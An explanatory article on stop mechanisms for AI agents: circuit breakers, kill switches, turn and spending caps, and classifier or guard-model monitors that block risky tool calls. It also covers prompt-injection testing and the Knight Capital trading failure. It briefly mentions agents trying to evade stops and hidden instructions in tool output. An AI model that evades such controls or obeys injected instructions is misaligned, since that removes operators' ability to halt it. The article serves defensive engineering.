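# Circuit breakers and emergency shutdown for AI agents: limiting cost and containing harm

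## What circuit breakers and emergency stops do in an AI agent system

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It chooses an action, carries it out through a tool such as a command line or an email service, reads the result and chooses again. One request can set off dozens of actions, and usually nobody approves each one. Operators therefore add controls that halt the loop. A circuit breaker automatically blocks further activity when a measured quantity crosses a set limit, and a person or a rule can later reset it. An emergency stop, or kill switch, lets a person halt one agent or a group of agents. In severe cases, an automatic rule may do the same.

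Engineers took the term "circuit breaker" from household wiring and "emergency stop" from the factory floor, and they use both loosely. TechTarget, a trade publication, classes circuit breakers as one type of kill switch and gives token spending limits as an example of a trigger. (Tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes, and providers bill by the token.) That definition combines two purposes. Cost control limits the money, tokens or computing time that an agent uses. Safety containment prevents or limits harm from the agent's actions, however little the agent costs to run. The two purposes differ because an agent spends money at one point in its loop and changes the outside world at another.

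### The agent loop

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle inside OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Other agents work in much the same way.

1. The agent software assembles a prompt from the user's request, its standing instructions and a description of the available tools.
2. It sends the prompt to the model, which generates a response.
3. If the response is a final answer, the loop ends. Otherwise the response contains a tool call, a request to outside software to do something such as run a command or change a database.
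4. The agent software carries out the tool call and adds the output to the prompt.
5. It sends the longer prompt to the model, and the cycle repeats from step 2.

In an example from Anthropic's documentation for its agent toolkit, a user asks the agent to fix the failing tests in a file. On the first pass through the loop, the model runs the tests and gets three failures. On the second it reads two files, and on the third it edits one of them and reruns the tests, which now succeed. On the fourth it writes a short summary with no tool call, and the loop ends. The task takes four model calls and five tool calls, and only the edit is meant to change the code.

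Model calls account for most of the cost. GitHub's *The agent loop* notes that each pass through the loop is exactly one model call and that the model receives the full history every time. Costs can therefore grow faster than the number of passes. If a prompt starts at 1,000 tokens and each pass adds another 1,000, the model reads 55,000 tokens over ten passes and 210,000 over twenty. Providers reduce this growth by reusing earlier computation for the unchanged beginning of a prompt, and Bolin reports that the work then grows in proportion to the prompt's length rather than to its square.

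The outside world changes at step 4. Anthropic separates tools that only read, such as a file search, from tools that modify state, such as an editor or a command line. Bolin notes that a coding agent's main output is often the code it leaves on the user's machine, with the closing message secondary. Other tools can do more serious harm. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* lists financial loss, safety risks and breakdowns in critical processes among the possible results when an acting agent fails. The price of a step doesn't indicate how much harm it can do, since a command that deletes a directory takes about as many tokens as one that lists its contents.

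### Closed, open and half-open

Software circuit breakers are older than AI agents. A breaker sits between a caller and the service it calls, and counts failures. Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker pattern*, a guide for cloud developers, defines it as a state machine with three states and fixed rules for moving between them. The states' names follow electrical usage, in which current flows through a closed circuit and stops at an open one.

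A circuit breaker might be set to open after 5 failures in 10 calls, wait 30 seconds and then let 1 trial call through. It starts closed, letting every call through and recording the outcomes of the latest 10. If the second, fifth, seventh, ninth and tenth calls fail, the breaker opens after the tenth. For the next 30 seconds it immediately rejects every call with an error, and none reach the service behind it. The breaker then becomes half-open, which means it lets the next call through as a trial and rejects all others until the result comes back. If the trial succeeds, the breaker closes and starts a new count. If it fails, the breaker opens for another 30 seconds.

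Four terms describe these controls. The trigger is the measured condition that makes the control act, here five failures in ten calls. The trip is the moment it blocks activity. The reset condition is what must be true before activity may resume, here a 30-second wait and one successful trial. A latched stop stays in force until an authorised person releases it, however much time passes.

Resilience4j's *CircuitBreaker*, the manual for a widely used Java library, shows how much a breaker's behavior depends on its settings. A developer can reproduce the example above with the library, but the defaults are slower, with a window of 100 calls, a wait of 60 seconds and ten trial calls. The library also does not compute a failure rate until it has recorded a minimum number of calls, so if the minimum is ten, nine failures out of nine do not trip the breaker. That is sensible for a flaky network,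 where a few early errors mean little, but much less so where one call can do lasting damage. The breaker does not limit the number of calls while it is closed. If twenty are attempted, all twenty go ahead.

The same library has a latched stop, a "forced open" state that denies every call until someone changes it. *Circuit Breaker* (Fowler, 2014) builds the breaker in two stages. The first version stays open until something outside it intervenes, which Fowler considers reasonable for the breakers in a building. The second retries after an interval and resets itself, because software can check whether the service is working again. Self-reset suits network faults, which often clear without help. A trial call can show that a server is answering, but not that an agent has stopped misreading its instructions.

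### From house wiring to remote calls

Nygard (2007) popularized the circuit breaker pattern in *Release It!*, a book on keeping large software systems running, though Brooker (2022), in *Will circuit breakers solve my problems?*, points out that it is less clear whether Nygard invented it. The book's explanation, excerpted in O'Reilly's *Circuit Breaker*, begins with household electricity. Early householders plugged too many appliances into one circuit, the wires heated up in proportion to the square of the current, and some houses burned down. The industry introduced fuses, which burn out and cut the current before the wires can start a fire, and later breakers, which do the same job but can be reset.

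In software, a circuit breaker mainly protects a system from failures in the services it calls. In the slides *Failure Comes in Flavors* (2012), Nygard tells developers that their first job is to protect their system from its connections to other systems, since any remote call can eventually hang and bring the system down. A caller that waits on a dead service runs out of memory and connections, then fails its own callers. The breaker cuts the wait short and, as Fowler notes, also spares the struggling service further load. It wasn't designed to prevent harm from calls that succeed. If an agent deletes the wrong customer records through a healthy database, every call succeeds and the breaker stays closed.

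Agents still need the original kind of protection. *HiveMind* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026) starts from a run in which eleven coding agents shared one account with a model provider. Three of them failed on connection errors, each after using about 45,000 tokens. The team built a relay between agents and provider that includes a standard circuit breaker, which opens at a 50 per cent error rate over 20 requests, waits 10 seconds and sends one trial request. In simulations with ten or more agents, the relay cut failure rates from 72–100 per cent to 0–18 per cent. The breaker may account for little of this improvement, because the relay does several other things, and when the team switched off its parts in turn, automatic retries of failed requests mattered most.

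Breakers can also make a failure worse by cutting off parts of a system that still work. Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, describes a database that keeps customers' records on separate machines by initial letter. If the machine for A to H is overloaded, a breaker around the whole database must either let requests through to that machine or block requests for I to Z as well. Brooker argues that modern systems are designed so that one part can fail while the rest keeps working, and that breakers turn these partial failures into complete ones. An agent with a single breaker around all its tools runs the same risk, because a fault in the email service could also cut off the calendar and the file store.

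Stock exchanges also use the term "circuit breaker" for halts in trading. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) uses it for a training method that interrupts harmful internal states of a model. That method is different from a control that stops an agent from outside.

### Fuses, rate limits, timeouts, approvals and emergency stops

Several other controls resemble the circuit breaker, and product descriptions often mix them up. They are easier to tell apart by who acts, what the control blocks and what lifts the block.

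| Control | Who or what acts | What it blocks | What releases it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breaker | An automatic rule, on a measured quantity | Further calls through the breaker | The reset condition: a wait and a trial, or a person |
| Fuse | An automatic rule, once | Everything after the limit | Nothing; someone must replace it or start a new run |
| Rate limit | An automatic rule, on calls or tokens per period | Only calls above the permitted pace | The passage of time |
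| Timeout | A clock on one call or one run | The rest of that call or run | Nothing; the next call gets a fresh clock |
| Approval step | A person, before the action | One proposed action | That person's consent |
| Emergency stop | A person, or an automatic rule in severe cases | An agent or a group of agents | An authorised person, if the stop is latched |

*Agent Circuit Breakers* (2026), an engineer's blog post on tianpan.co, compares a cap on the number of steps an agent can take to a fuse, because the cap trips only after the damage is done and teams respond by raising the limit. Householders similarly defeated real fuses by replacing blown ones with copper pennies, according to DevPath's *Circuit Breaker*, a course text that follows Nygard's chapter. The comparison is slightly inaccurate about timing, since a fuse acts before the house burns. A step cap trips late because a count of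 steps does not measure damage, and a resettable breaker that used the same count would trip just as late.

Three Dots Labs' *Circuit Breaker*, a programming course, calls a rate limit preventive, because the developer sets it before anything goes wrong, and a breaker reactive, because it responds to failures. HiveMind has both. Its rate limiter holds a request back until the oldest one drops out of the past minute's count, then lets it through. An agent that is doing harm would continue under such a limit, only more slowly. Timeouts are narrower still, but breakers often count them as failures. In Fowler's example code, each call that times out adds one to the failure count.

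*Stop Means Stop* (2026), a study of agent frameworks, finds that every major framework ships some form of approval step, run cancellation and timeout. Only the approval step brings in a person's judgement before an action. When a person or a rule refuses a tool call, the action is blocked but the agent keeps running. According to Anthropic's toolkit documentation, the model receives the refusal as the tool's result and typically tries another way. Approval also differs from isolation. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, permission modes determine whether the agent asks before it acts, while a sandbox (a closed-off environment) limits what the action can touch once it runs.

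An emergency stop shuts down the agent itself. TechTarget compares it to the red button beside a factory machine and describes a hard stop that cuts network connections, ends running processes and revokes the agent's keys to other systems. A circuit breaker, according to TechTarget, may halt only the malfunctioning part. Emergency stops can also extend beyond a single agent, up to a developer withdrawing a model from all its users, sometimes on a government's order.

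### One stop for money, another for harm

A request such as "improve this codebase" has no natural end, and an agent may work on it for as long as someone pays. Anthropic's toolkit therefore lets a developer set a budget in dollars and ends the run with an error once spending reaches it. This limit controls only cost, since it stops the run at the same amount whether the agent has been making good edits or wrecking the project.

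The same company's coding agent, Claude Code, has a safety circuit breaker that does not depend on spending. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) checks each tool call and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. Three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, trip the breaker, which ends automatic operation and makes Claude Code go back to asking a person about its actions. The breaker resets when that person approves the action in question, according to Claude Almanac, an unofficial copy of the documentation. The breaker depends on the classifier's accuracy, because harmful calls that the classifier misses do not count toward either limit.

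*PROACT-Agent* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "circuit-breaking" for a stricter design. Before each new model call, a guard model reads the whole run so far and stops the agent if it judges the run unsafe. Unlike HiveMind's breaker, which tries again after ten seconds, this design has no half-open state. In AgentDojo, a test environment in which attackers hide instructions in the data that an agent reads, the guard cut the success rate of targeted attacks from 20.82 to 0.40 per cent, excluding attacks that only aim to disable the agent. It does well there partly because the hidden instruction arrives in a tool's output, which the guard reads before the model can act on it. Checking at this point is a weakness when the agent itself takes the first harmful step. If the agent emails a confidential file to the wrong address, the guard reads about it only after the email has been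 sent.

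## Deciding whether a stop protects money or prevents harm

The name of a stop is a poor guide to what it protects. Some companies describe a cap on an agent's steps as a safety feature, and one security company sells a kill switch that acts at the same point in the loop as a spending limit. Five questions give a more reliable answer:

1. What quantity does the stop count?
2. Does the feared loss grow with that quantity?
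3. What does the stop block when it trips?
4. What happens to in-flight actions, meaning those already started when the stop comes?
5. Who may release it?

A stop can limit a loss only if it counts something that rises with that loss. The same stop can work well against one loss and be useless against another, so whoever classifies it has to first name the loss they are worried about.

An agent can lose its owner's money by running up a bill with the model provider, or by giving away, misdirecting or gambling the money it handles. TechTarget gives the example of a support agent that issues refunds outside the company's policy. A daily cap on that agent's refunds would be safety containment because it limits the harm directly, while a daily cap on its token bill would be cost control, even though both caps are in dollars.

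An operator can stop an agent by blocking its model calls or its tool calls. Blocking model calls ends the spending and prevents the agent's next decision, but a tool call the model has already requested can still run. Blocking tool calls prevents further changes to the outside world, though the agent may keep spending as it looks for another way to complete its task.

An action already under way when the stop comes rarely matters to a budget, because one more call costs a few cents, but it can do serious harm. *Stop Means Stop* sets the cutoff at the commit point, after which a tool cannot undo its action by itself. For an email, that is when the tool hands it over for delivery. A safety stop has to act before that point, and the study found that none of the six agent frameworks it tested reliably does so.

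Who should release a stop depends on the kind of loss it prevents. Whoever pays the bill can release a spending stop, since they only need to decide whether the work is worth more money. A safety stop needs someone who can tell whether the fault is gone. Narrative, a data-software company, limits the number of model calls in each agent run and advises developers in its documentation to raise the limit if it is too low. That is sensible advice for a cost ceiling, but it would be bad advice if the agent had hit the limit by repeatedly calling a payment tool.

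### A 20-cent deletion and an all-night loop

Suppose an agent has a budget of $50 per run and access to a company's production database, the live one that customers use. It has spent $3 on a cleanup task when it mistakes that database for a test copy and deletes it with a call that costs 20 cents.

The budget counts dollars paid to the model provider, but the feared loss does not grow with that spending. The agent deletes the company's whole database as the bill rises from $3.00 to $3.20, then carries on because $46.80 of the budget remains. Even if the budget ran out at that moment, it would block only further model calls, and the database would already be gone. The person with authority over the budget would see a cheap run that had used about 6 per cent of its allowance.

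Lowering the budget wouldn't reliably prevent this deletion. The limit would have to end the run before the bill reached $3.20, and nobody knows that figure in advance. Only a limit below the price of a single call would be certain to work, and it would also prevent all useful work.

A rule that counts delete commands aimed at the live database, with a limit of zero, is much better at preventing harm. The loss grows with the number of these commands. The rule blocks each command before it reaches the database, regardless of the call's price, so no deletion is already under way. The database's owner decides on any exceptions.

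In the reverse case, a second agent can only read files and gets stuck searching for a setting that doesn't exist. It makes one call every ten seconds, at 20 cents each, from ten in the evening until six in the morning. By then it has made 2,880 calls, costing $576, without changing anything.

A $50 budget works very well here. It ends the run after 250 calls, or about 42 minutes. Each dollar it counts is a dollar lost, and a search still running when the budget runs out adds 20 cents at most. A safety breaker would probably miss the problem. The one in Claude Code, for instance, counts calls that a classifier has blocked as dangerous, so a harmless search wouldn't add to the count.

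### What vendors say their stops are for

Anthropic's toolkit, the Claude Agent SDK, lets developers set a dollar budget and a limit on turns, or passes through the loop. According to Anthropic, if the developer sets neither, the loop runs until the model finishes by itself. The toolkit's *Changelog* gives only a financial purpose for the budget, "helping prevent unexpected costs". The turn limit also limits spending, but less precisely, because turns differ in price.

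OpenAI's Agents SDK raises an error when a run exceeds its turn limit. In *MaxTurnsExceeded error during agent tool execution*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, a developer reported that the run ended and they could not retrieve the last tool result, although some of the work appeared to be complete. The limit worked as a cost control, but this is an awkward way to stop an agent that makes changes, because the operator may not know which changes went through.

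The table below compares the purpose each maker states or implies with the answer we get from applying the five questions. The purposes are vendors' claims, except in the timeouts row, where *Stop Means Stop* infers the purpose from how frameworks present the feature.

| Mechanism | What it counts | What it blocks | Stated purpose | What it protects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Agent SDK turn limit | Turns, including the final reply | The rest of the run | To cap the loop (Anthropic) | Money, roughly |
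| Claude Agent SDK budget | Dollars spent | The rest of the session | To prevent unexpected costs (*Changelog*) | Money |
| OpenAI Agents SDK turn limit | Turns | The rest of the run | To end runs that pass the limit (OpenAI) | Money, roughly |
| Narrative iteration limit | Model calls | The rest of the run | Safety net against runaway tool loops, and cost ceiling (Narrative) | Money; harm only if it builds up call by call |
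| Timeouts in LangGraph, Microsoft Agent Framework, OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI | Elapsed time | Whatever remains at the deadline | Implied: no action after the deadline (*Stop Means Stop*) | Time and money; harm only if it builds up slowly |
| MuleSoft gateway budgets | Tokens or dollars, by user, role or group | Further model requests | To avoid surprise bills (MuleSoft) | Money |
| MuleSoft Agent Kill Switch | Nothing; a person decides | A request, a session, an agent or a whole customer account | To halt misbehaving agents and costly loops (MuleSoft) | Either, if someone acts in time |
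| CrowdStrike AI Kill Switch | Nothing; a person decides | The agent's access to its models | To keep people in control of agents (EconoTimes) | Money, and harm from later decisions |

MuleSoft sells software that connects business systems, including a gateway that agents' traffic passes through. It announced its Agent Kill Switch as a way to stop both an agent that is making things up in front of a customer and one that is using up a month's token budget in minutes. In a later post, MuleSoft leaves out cost and presents the switch as a response to AI laboratories' disclosures in the summer of 2026 that their models had behaved in unintended ways during tests. The switch can serve either purpose because a person triggers it, rather than a measured quantity. MuleSoft argues that a person should make this decision.

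MuleSoft also claims that the switch revokes an agent's credentials, so the stop holds even if the agent tries to evade it. Operators can choose between a soft stop, which lets work in progress finish, and a hard stop, which cuts the agent's traffic at once. A soft stop is fine for an expensive loop, but it would let an agent that is halfway through wrongly deleting records delete the rest. MuleSoft says a "Restore" command returns the agent to its exact state before the freeze, without manual data repairs. The command can restore the agent's own state, but it can't recall an email the agent has already sent.

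MuleSoft keeps day-to-day spending control separate from the switch. Its gateway refuses a request once a user, team or agent has used up a prepaid budget, and MuleSoft scheduled per-team caps for general release in the third quarter of 2026. The division makes sense because an automatic limit suits spending, which software can count exactly, and the switch is for cases that nobody foresaw.

CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, launched its AI Kill Switch on 3 November 2026. The press release, quoted in Slashdot's *Can CrowdStrike's New 'AI Kill Switch' Shut Down Rogue AI Agents?* (2026), describes a tool that ends an agent where it runs, keeps it from launching again and cuts off its network access. The feature available on launch day only blocks an agent's access to its models through a connected gateway, according to EconoTimes' *CrowdStrike Launches AI Kill Switch as Wider Agent Controls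 Remain in Development* (2026). The company was still developing controls over the machines, cloud services and applications that agents act on, and it gave no date for terminating agents on users' devices. The summary of CrowdStrike's own blog post (2026) also describes control over model access now and a foundation for wider containment later.

The launch version therefore cuts the loop at the model call, where a spending limit also acts. This prevents the agent from making new decisions, which helps if the agent needs many more steps to do its damage. It does not by itself stop a script that the agent has already started. Because a person must decide both to cut the agent off and to reinstate it, "emergency stop" is a better term for the tool than "circuit breaker", which is what a CrowdStrike executive compared it to in *CrowdStrike launches AI kill switch that it says can stop internal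 agents* (Subin, 2026).

Even the full product would not undo past actions. Gartner analyst Apeksha Kaushik, quoted by Slashdot, calls such a switch "an emergency brake, not a rewind button". It may prevent further actions, but it might not reverse messages already sent or transactions already begun. Kaushik adds that its value depends on how quickly someone detects the abnormal behavior.

### Knight Capital and the pre-trade limit

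In some businesses, the financial loss that a limit measures is also the harm. Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 after a faulty trading program ran for 45 minutes. The program was not an AI agent, but it too acted repeatedly on the outside world without anyone approving each step.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated the loss, and its order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), traces it to Knight's order router, which split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. An old routine in the router had once contained a simple stop. It counted the shares traded and sent no more small orders once it had filled the customer's order. Knight stopped using the routine in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 the firm moved the counter to another part of the code and did not retest the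 routine.

In late July 2012 Knight installed new code on the router's servers, but a technician missed one of the eight. The new code reused a signal that had once switched on the old routine. When orders carrying that signal reached the eighth server on 1 August, it ran the old routine without a working counter. The router sent out millions of small orders to fill 212 customer orders, which produced more than 4 million trades. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and owed about $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without owning.

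Knight had limits, but each one fails at least one of the five questions. One control restricted how far an order's price could stray from the market, but the loss grew with the number of shares, and the control did not apply to the 212 orders anyway. Knight also had a $2 million ceiling on the total position in the account where the unmatched trades accumulated. This ceiling measured the right quantity, and at that morning's average pace, Knight's unwanted positions grew by more than $2 million every second. But the ceiling was not connected to the router, so exceeding it did not block any orders.

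Staff could see positions building up in the account, but the screen showed them only after the trades had happened. It raised no automatic alerts and did not display the limits, so the person watching had to know them. It also lagged when volumes were high. Elsewhere in the firm, Knight had the kind of stop it needed here, which automatically shut down trading in certain strategies of one trading group when losses passed a limit.

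Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system from the market, so its engineers tried to repair the router while it was still trading. One attempt made the problem worse. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, and those servers began running the old routine as well. An internal system had sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but Knight had not designed these as alerts and nobody acted on them.

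The SEC had adopted a rule against this kind of failure, Rule 15c3-5, in November 2010. *§ 240.15c3–5* (2011), in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires brokers with direct market access to reject any order that would take them past a preset credit or capital threshold. Knight agreed to pay $12 million, without admitting or denying the findings, in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

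The five questions suit such a threshold well:

- **Quantity counted:** the capital that the broker has at risk.
- **Growth of the loss:** the larger the position, the more the broker can lose on it.
- **What it blocks:** new orders, before they reach the market.
- **In-flight actions:** orders already sent may still trade, so the threshold has to include them. The SEC criticized Knight's position limits for leaving out outstanding orders.
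- **Release:** the broker must keep its financial controls under its own "direct and exclusive control".

FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the US brokerage industry's own regulator, describes how firms weaken such limits. Some set thresholds that are unreasonable for their business. Others lack adequate rules for changing a threshold during the day, such as requiring approval beforehand and ensuring that temporary changes are reversed.

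Knight's limit on capital would have protected other investors as well as the firm, because fewer trades would have meant less disruption. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of the trading while the price moved by more than 10 per cent, and some investors got worse prices as a result. A cap on the router's computing bill would probably have achieved nothing, because the router normally sent large numbers of orders.

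Even in this favorable case, the rule requires more than a capital limit. Brokers must also reject orders that appear to be duplicates or that exceed set price or size limits, and they need separate controls for other legal requirements. Knight failed to mark many of its sales as short sales, meaning sales of shares it did not own. Failing to mark a short sale is a violation regardless of the sale's size, and a capital limit does not measure such violations.

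### Whether one budget can do both jobs

Narrative describes its iteration limit as both a safety net and a cost ceiling. This description has some merit, since an agent that stops sooner has less time to do damage, but it leaves open how much protection an operator gets from a lower limit.

A budget also limits harm when the harm builds up steadily as the agent spends. If each dollar spent can cause at most *h* dollars of harm, a budget of *C* dollars limits the harm to *h* × *C*. Suppose a billing agent spends 20 cents on each invoice and overcharges the customer by $100 each time, so *h* is 500. A $50 budget limits the overcharges to $25,000, and a $5 budget limits them to $2,500.

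That limit holds only while each harmful action has a minimum price. If the agent gains a tool that sends invoices in bulk, a single 20-cent call can overcharge 10,000 customers by a total of $1 million without exceeding either budget. A cap on invoices sent per hour would still work, provided it counts invoices rather than tool calls. The database deletion is the extreme case, since one cheap call does all the harm.

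A low budget might make a disaster less likely, even if it can't make one smaller. Suppose every call carries an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of a disastrous mistake. A $50 budget allows 250 calls at 20 cents each, so the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.999²⁵⁰, or about 22 per cent. A $5 budget allows 25 calls, which lowers the chance to about 2.5 per cent. This is the best argument for using a budget as a safety measure, and it justifies tight limits on an untested agent. But the budget reduces the risk only to the extent that it reduces the work. If the operator still needs the work done and starts ten runs of $5 each, the agent again makes 250 calls and the risk returns to 22 per cent.

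Tight limits also interrupt useful work. Anthropic notes that a limit of two turns would have stopped its example agent, which was repairing a file that failed its tests, before it edited anything. The agent would have done no damage to the file but would have left it unrepaired. Stopping slightly later can be worse, because a budget can run out partway through a change. An agent moving customer records, for example, might reach its limit after deleting the old copies and before writing the new ones. The lower the budget, the more often operators have to deal with such half-finished work.

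A safety stop may not limit costs if a person has to trigger it. Someone watching the all-night loop could have ended it with a kill switch at any moment, but every hour without anyone there would have added $72 to the bill.

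## Setting a spending limit that holds

The $50 budget ended the all-night search after 42 minutes because every call cost 20 cents and the recorded spending was always up to date. Both conditions are rare with real agents. Their calls tend to get more expensive as a run goes on, and recorded spending often lags behind actual spending.

### Why an agent's bill runs away

Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, give the total input of a run that resends its history with every call as

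*N* × *P* + *T* × *N*(*N* − 1)/2

where *N* is the number of model calls, *P* is the length of the opening prompt and *T* is the number of tokens that each tool result adds. The first term grows in step with the number of calls. The second grows roughly with its square, because the model rereads every earlier result on each call.

The table shows a run with an opening prompt of 5,000 tokens and tool results of 2,000 tokens each, at $5 per million input tokens. It leaves out the cost of the model's replies.

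| Model calls | Length of the last prompt | Total input tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 23,000 | 140,000 | $0.70 |
| 50 | 103,000 | 2,700,000 | $13.50 |
| 100 | 203,000 | 10,400,000 | $52.00 |
| 200 | 403,000 | 40,800,000 | $204.00 |

The 100-call run makes ten times as many calls as the 10-call run but costs 74 times as much. Providers charge less for the unchanged part of the prompt, which lowers the cost a lot, but the cost still grows faster than the number of calls. If the unchanged part cost a tenth of the normal price, the 100-call run would cost about $6, still 35 times as much as the 10-call run.

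Retries make a run longer and leave each failed attempt in the history. As a freeCodeCamp tutorial on agent loops points out, each new attempt then includes the cost of rereading all the earlier failures. Two agents can also keep answering each other's questions indefinitely without producing an error. Agents that start other agents multiply the bill. If each one starts three more, down to three levels below the first, a single request results in 40 agents running, each with its own growing history.

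*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 110 reports of budget problems from the issue trackers of open-source agent projects, 63 of them confirmed overruns. Retry loops were the largest group, with 27 reports. Another 22 concerned costs that users couldn't see properly, 13 concerned growing context and 11 concerned agents that delegate to other agents. These counts are rough, since a second rater often put reports in different groups. They also don't show how common overruns are, because Khan chose projects partly for having such reports.

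### What each kind of limit catches

| Limit | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Turn cap | A loop that never ends | A few very expensive turns |
| Token cap | A history that keeps growing | Price differences between models, and between input and output |
| Money cap per run | A high bill in one run, whatever the cause | Many cheap runs |
| Spending-rate limit | A sudden surge, such as dozens of agents starting at once | A slow loop that runs for days |
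| Repeated-call detector | An agent stuck on one call, often before it has spent much | A loop that rewords each request |
| Nested caps for user, team and company | Many cheap runs, or one user draining a shared account | Waste that stays within each allowance |

Developers often use turn caps as if they were spending limits. Khan tested the turn or step caps of three agent frameworks, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, on a task with a budget of about half a cent. With the wordiest model, spending was as high as 1,395 per cent of the budget. The budget was unusually small, but the result shows that the number of turns is only loosely related to cost.

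Google limits how fast some users of its Gemini models can spend. According to Google's *Rate limits*, the limit in any ten-minute period is $10 on the lowest paid tier and $200 on the two above it. The all-night search spent $12 every ten minutes, so it would have hit the $10 limit but could have run until morning under the $200 one.

A repeated-call detector compares each tool call with recent ones and trips after, say, five identical calls in a row. It can stop a loop of cheap calls long before a spending cap would. But it can also stop an agent that is properly checking every minute whether a long job has finished, so status-checking tools need an exception or a higher threshold.

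Nested caps work only if each level counts separately. OpenAI applies its user limits and its workspace cap independently, so raising one person's limit does not raise the company's. Administrators can easily misread a group cap as a shared pool. In Anthropic's *Claude apps gateway spend limits*, which covers companies whose developers share one account, it is an allowance for each member, so a cap of $500 a month lets a team of 40 spend $20,000. Agents that start other agents need the same nesting. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for running agents much as an operating system runs programs, counts each charge against the agent that incurred it and every agent above it, so a run doesn't get more money by starting helpers.

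### Alerts and hard caps

An alert notifies someone of spending but lets it continue, while a hard cap rejects further requests. Providers have used the word "limit" for both. In May 2024, Willison (2024) welcomed OpenAI's new monthly caps for projects. According to the settings page, requests over the cap would be rejected. In a later post on OpenAI's forum, *Project limits not being respected*, a customer reported that support staff had confirmed the project limits now only sent notifications. According to *Spend limits*, OpenAI's current documentation, both kinds are available, but an administrator has to switch on hard enforcement separately. The documentation includes warnings that a hard limit can interrupt production traffic and that recorded spending can still slightly exceed the limit.

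Anthropic sets a hard monthly spending cap for customer organizations on its standard tiers, from $500 on Start to $200,000 on Scale. Organizations on its Custom tier have no monthly cap and arrange their limits with Anthropic's account staff. Once an organization reaches its tier's cap, requests fail until the next month unless Anthropic raises the limit. Anthropic's *Rate limits* notes that the error has the same type as an ordinary rate-limit error, so a program that retries automatically will keep failing. A separate code in the message distinguishes the two. Customers can set lower limits for individual workspaces, but a limit on the default workspace may not count sessions of Anthropic's hosted agents, which do count toward the organization's own limit.

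Google's project caps for Gemini can take about ten minutes to act, and users pay for any overspend in that time (Stephen and Babar, 2026, *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs*). Google's *Billing* adds that long-running agent sessions may exceed the cap. Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* describes a newer control that estimates costs from list prices to act sooner. Requests already in progress still finish, and the customer pays for them.

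Anthropic's gateway checks a developer's past spending before each request but adds the request's cost only after the response. Anthropic calls the resulting figures "a circuit breaker rather than an invoice". If the database of past spending doesn't respond within two seconds, the gateway lets the request through by default. To enforce the cap, an administrator can have the gateway block such requests instead, but a database failure will then stop every developer's work.

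### How much a late meter lets through

The largest possible overspend follows from the delay. Suppose the meter runs *d* minutes behind and the agents spend at most *r* dollars a minute. When the true bill reaches the cap, the meter still shows the bill of *d* minutes earlier, so the agents can spend another *r* × *d* before the cap trips. At that point *n* calls may still be in flight, each costing up to *c*. Therefore

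overspend ≤ *r* × *d* + *n* × *c*

Suppose a group of agents spends $3 a minute, with a ten-minute delay and 20 calls in flight at up to 80 cents each. The group can overspend by $30 + $16 = $46, so an operator who can't afford to spend more than $500 should set the cap at $454. Google Cloud also recommends setting a budget slightly below the real limit.

The rate in this formula must be the highest the agents can reach, since an average taken early in a run will be too low. A spending-rate limit that acts promptly caps *r*, a limit on simultaneous calls caps *n*, and a limit on reply length lowers *c*. Without these limits, a ten-minute delay can be expensive. PPC Land's *Google finally adds Gemini API spend caps after billing chaos hit devs* mentions a developer whose charges grew by $200 in 20 minutes, a pace that would add $100 during the delay.

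Some overruns are too large for the stated delay to explain easily. In *~500$ in unauthorized Gemini API charges from a Vite-built client bundle*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user reports that usage reached €1,006.55 in May 2026 despite a monthly limit of €600. To exceed the limit by €406.55 in ten minutes, the calls would have had to cost more than €40 a minute, so either they came very quickly or the cap took longer than ten minutes to act.

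### Reserving the maximum cost before each call

An operator can avoid the overspend by setting aside money before a call instead of counting it afterwards. Hotels do something similar when they block an amount on a guest's card at check-in. For an agent, the method has five steps:

1. Work out the most the call can cost. A prompt of 60,000 tokens at $5 per million costs $0.30, and a reply of up to 20,000 tokens at $25 per million costs at most $0.50, so the maximum is $0.80.
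2. Add this to the money already spent and the money reserved for other calls. If the total exceeds the cap, refuse the call. Otherwise record the reservation. The check and the recording must happen as one step, so that no other agent can claim the same money in between.
3. Send the call, with the reply limited to 20,000 tokens.
4. When the reply arrives, replace the reservation with the actual cost. If the call cost $0.20, the other $0.60 becomes available again.
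5. If the connection fails and nobody knows whether the provider charged for the call, count the full $0.80. *Agent libOS* does this, and releases a reservation only when it is certain that the call never started.

Spending plus reservations never exceeds the cap, and no call costs more than its reservation, so the bill can't exceed the cap. The provider's slow meter no longer matters, because the operator updates its own count before each call goes out.

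The drawback of this certainty is that the method refuses some calls that the budget could have covered. Suppose $490 of a $500 cap is already spent and 20 agents each try to make a call at the same moment. Twelve reservations of $0.80 fit, bringing the total to $499.60, and the other eight agents have to wait. If each call actually costs $0.20, all 20 would have cost only $4. The first twelve calls release $7.20 when they finish, and the waiting agents can then try again. Near the end of the budget, the refusal is final. With $0.79 left, the method blocks a call that would have cost $0.20 because it cannot reserve $0.80.

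A check without a reservation is much weaker. The freeCodeCamp tutorial rightly recommends checking the limit before each call, but its code counts only the tokens already used. With a limit of 15,000 tokens, a run that has used 14,999 can start a call of any size.

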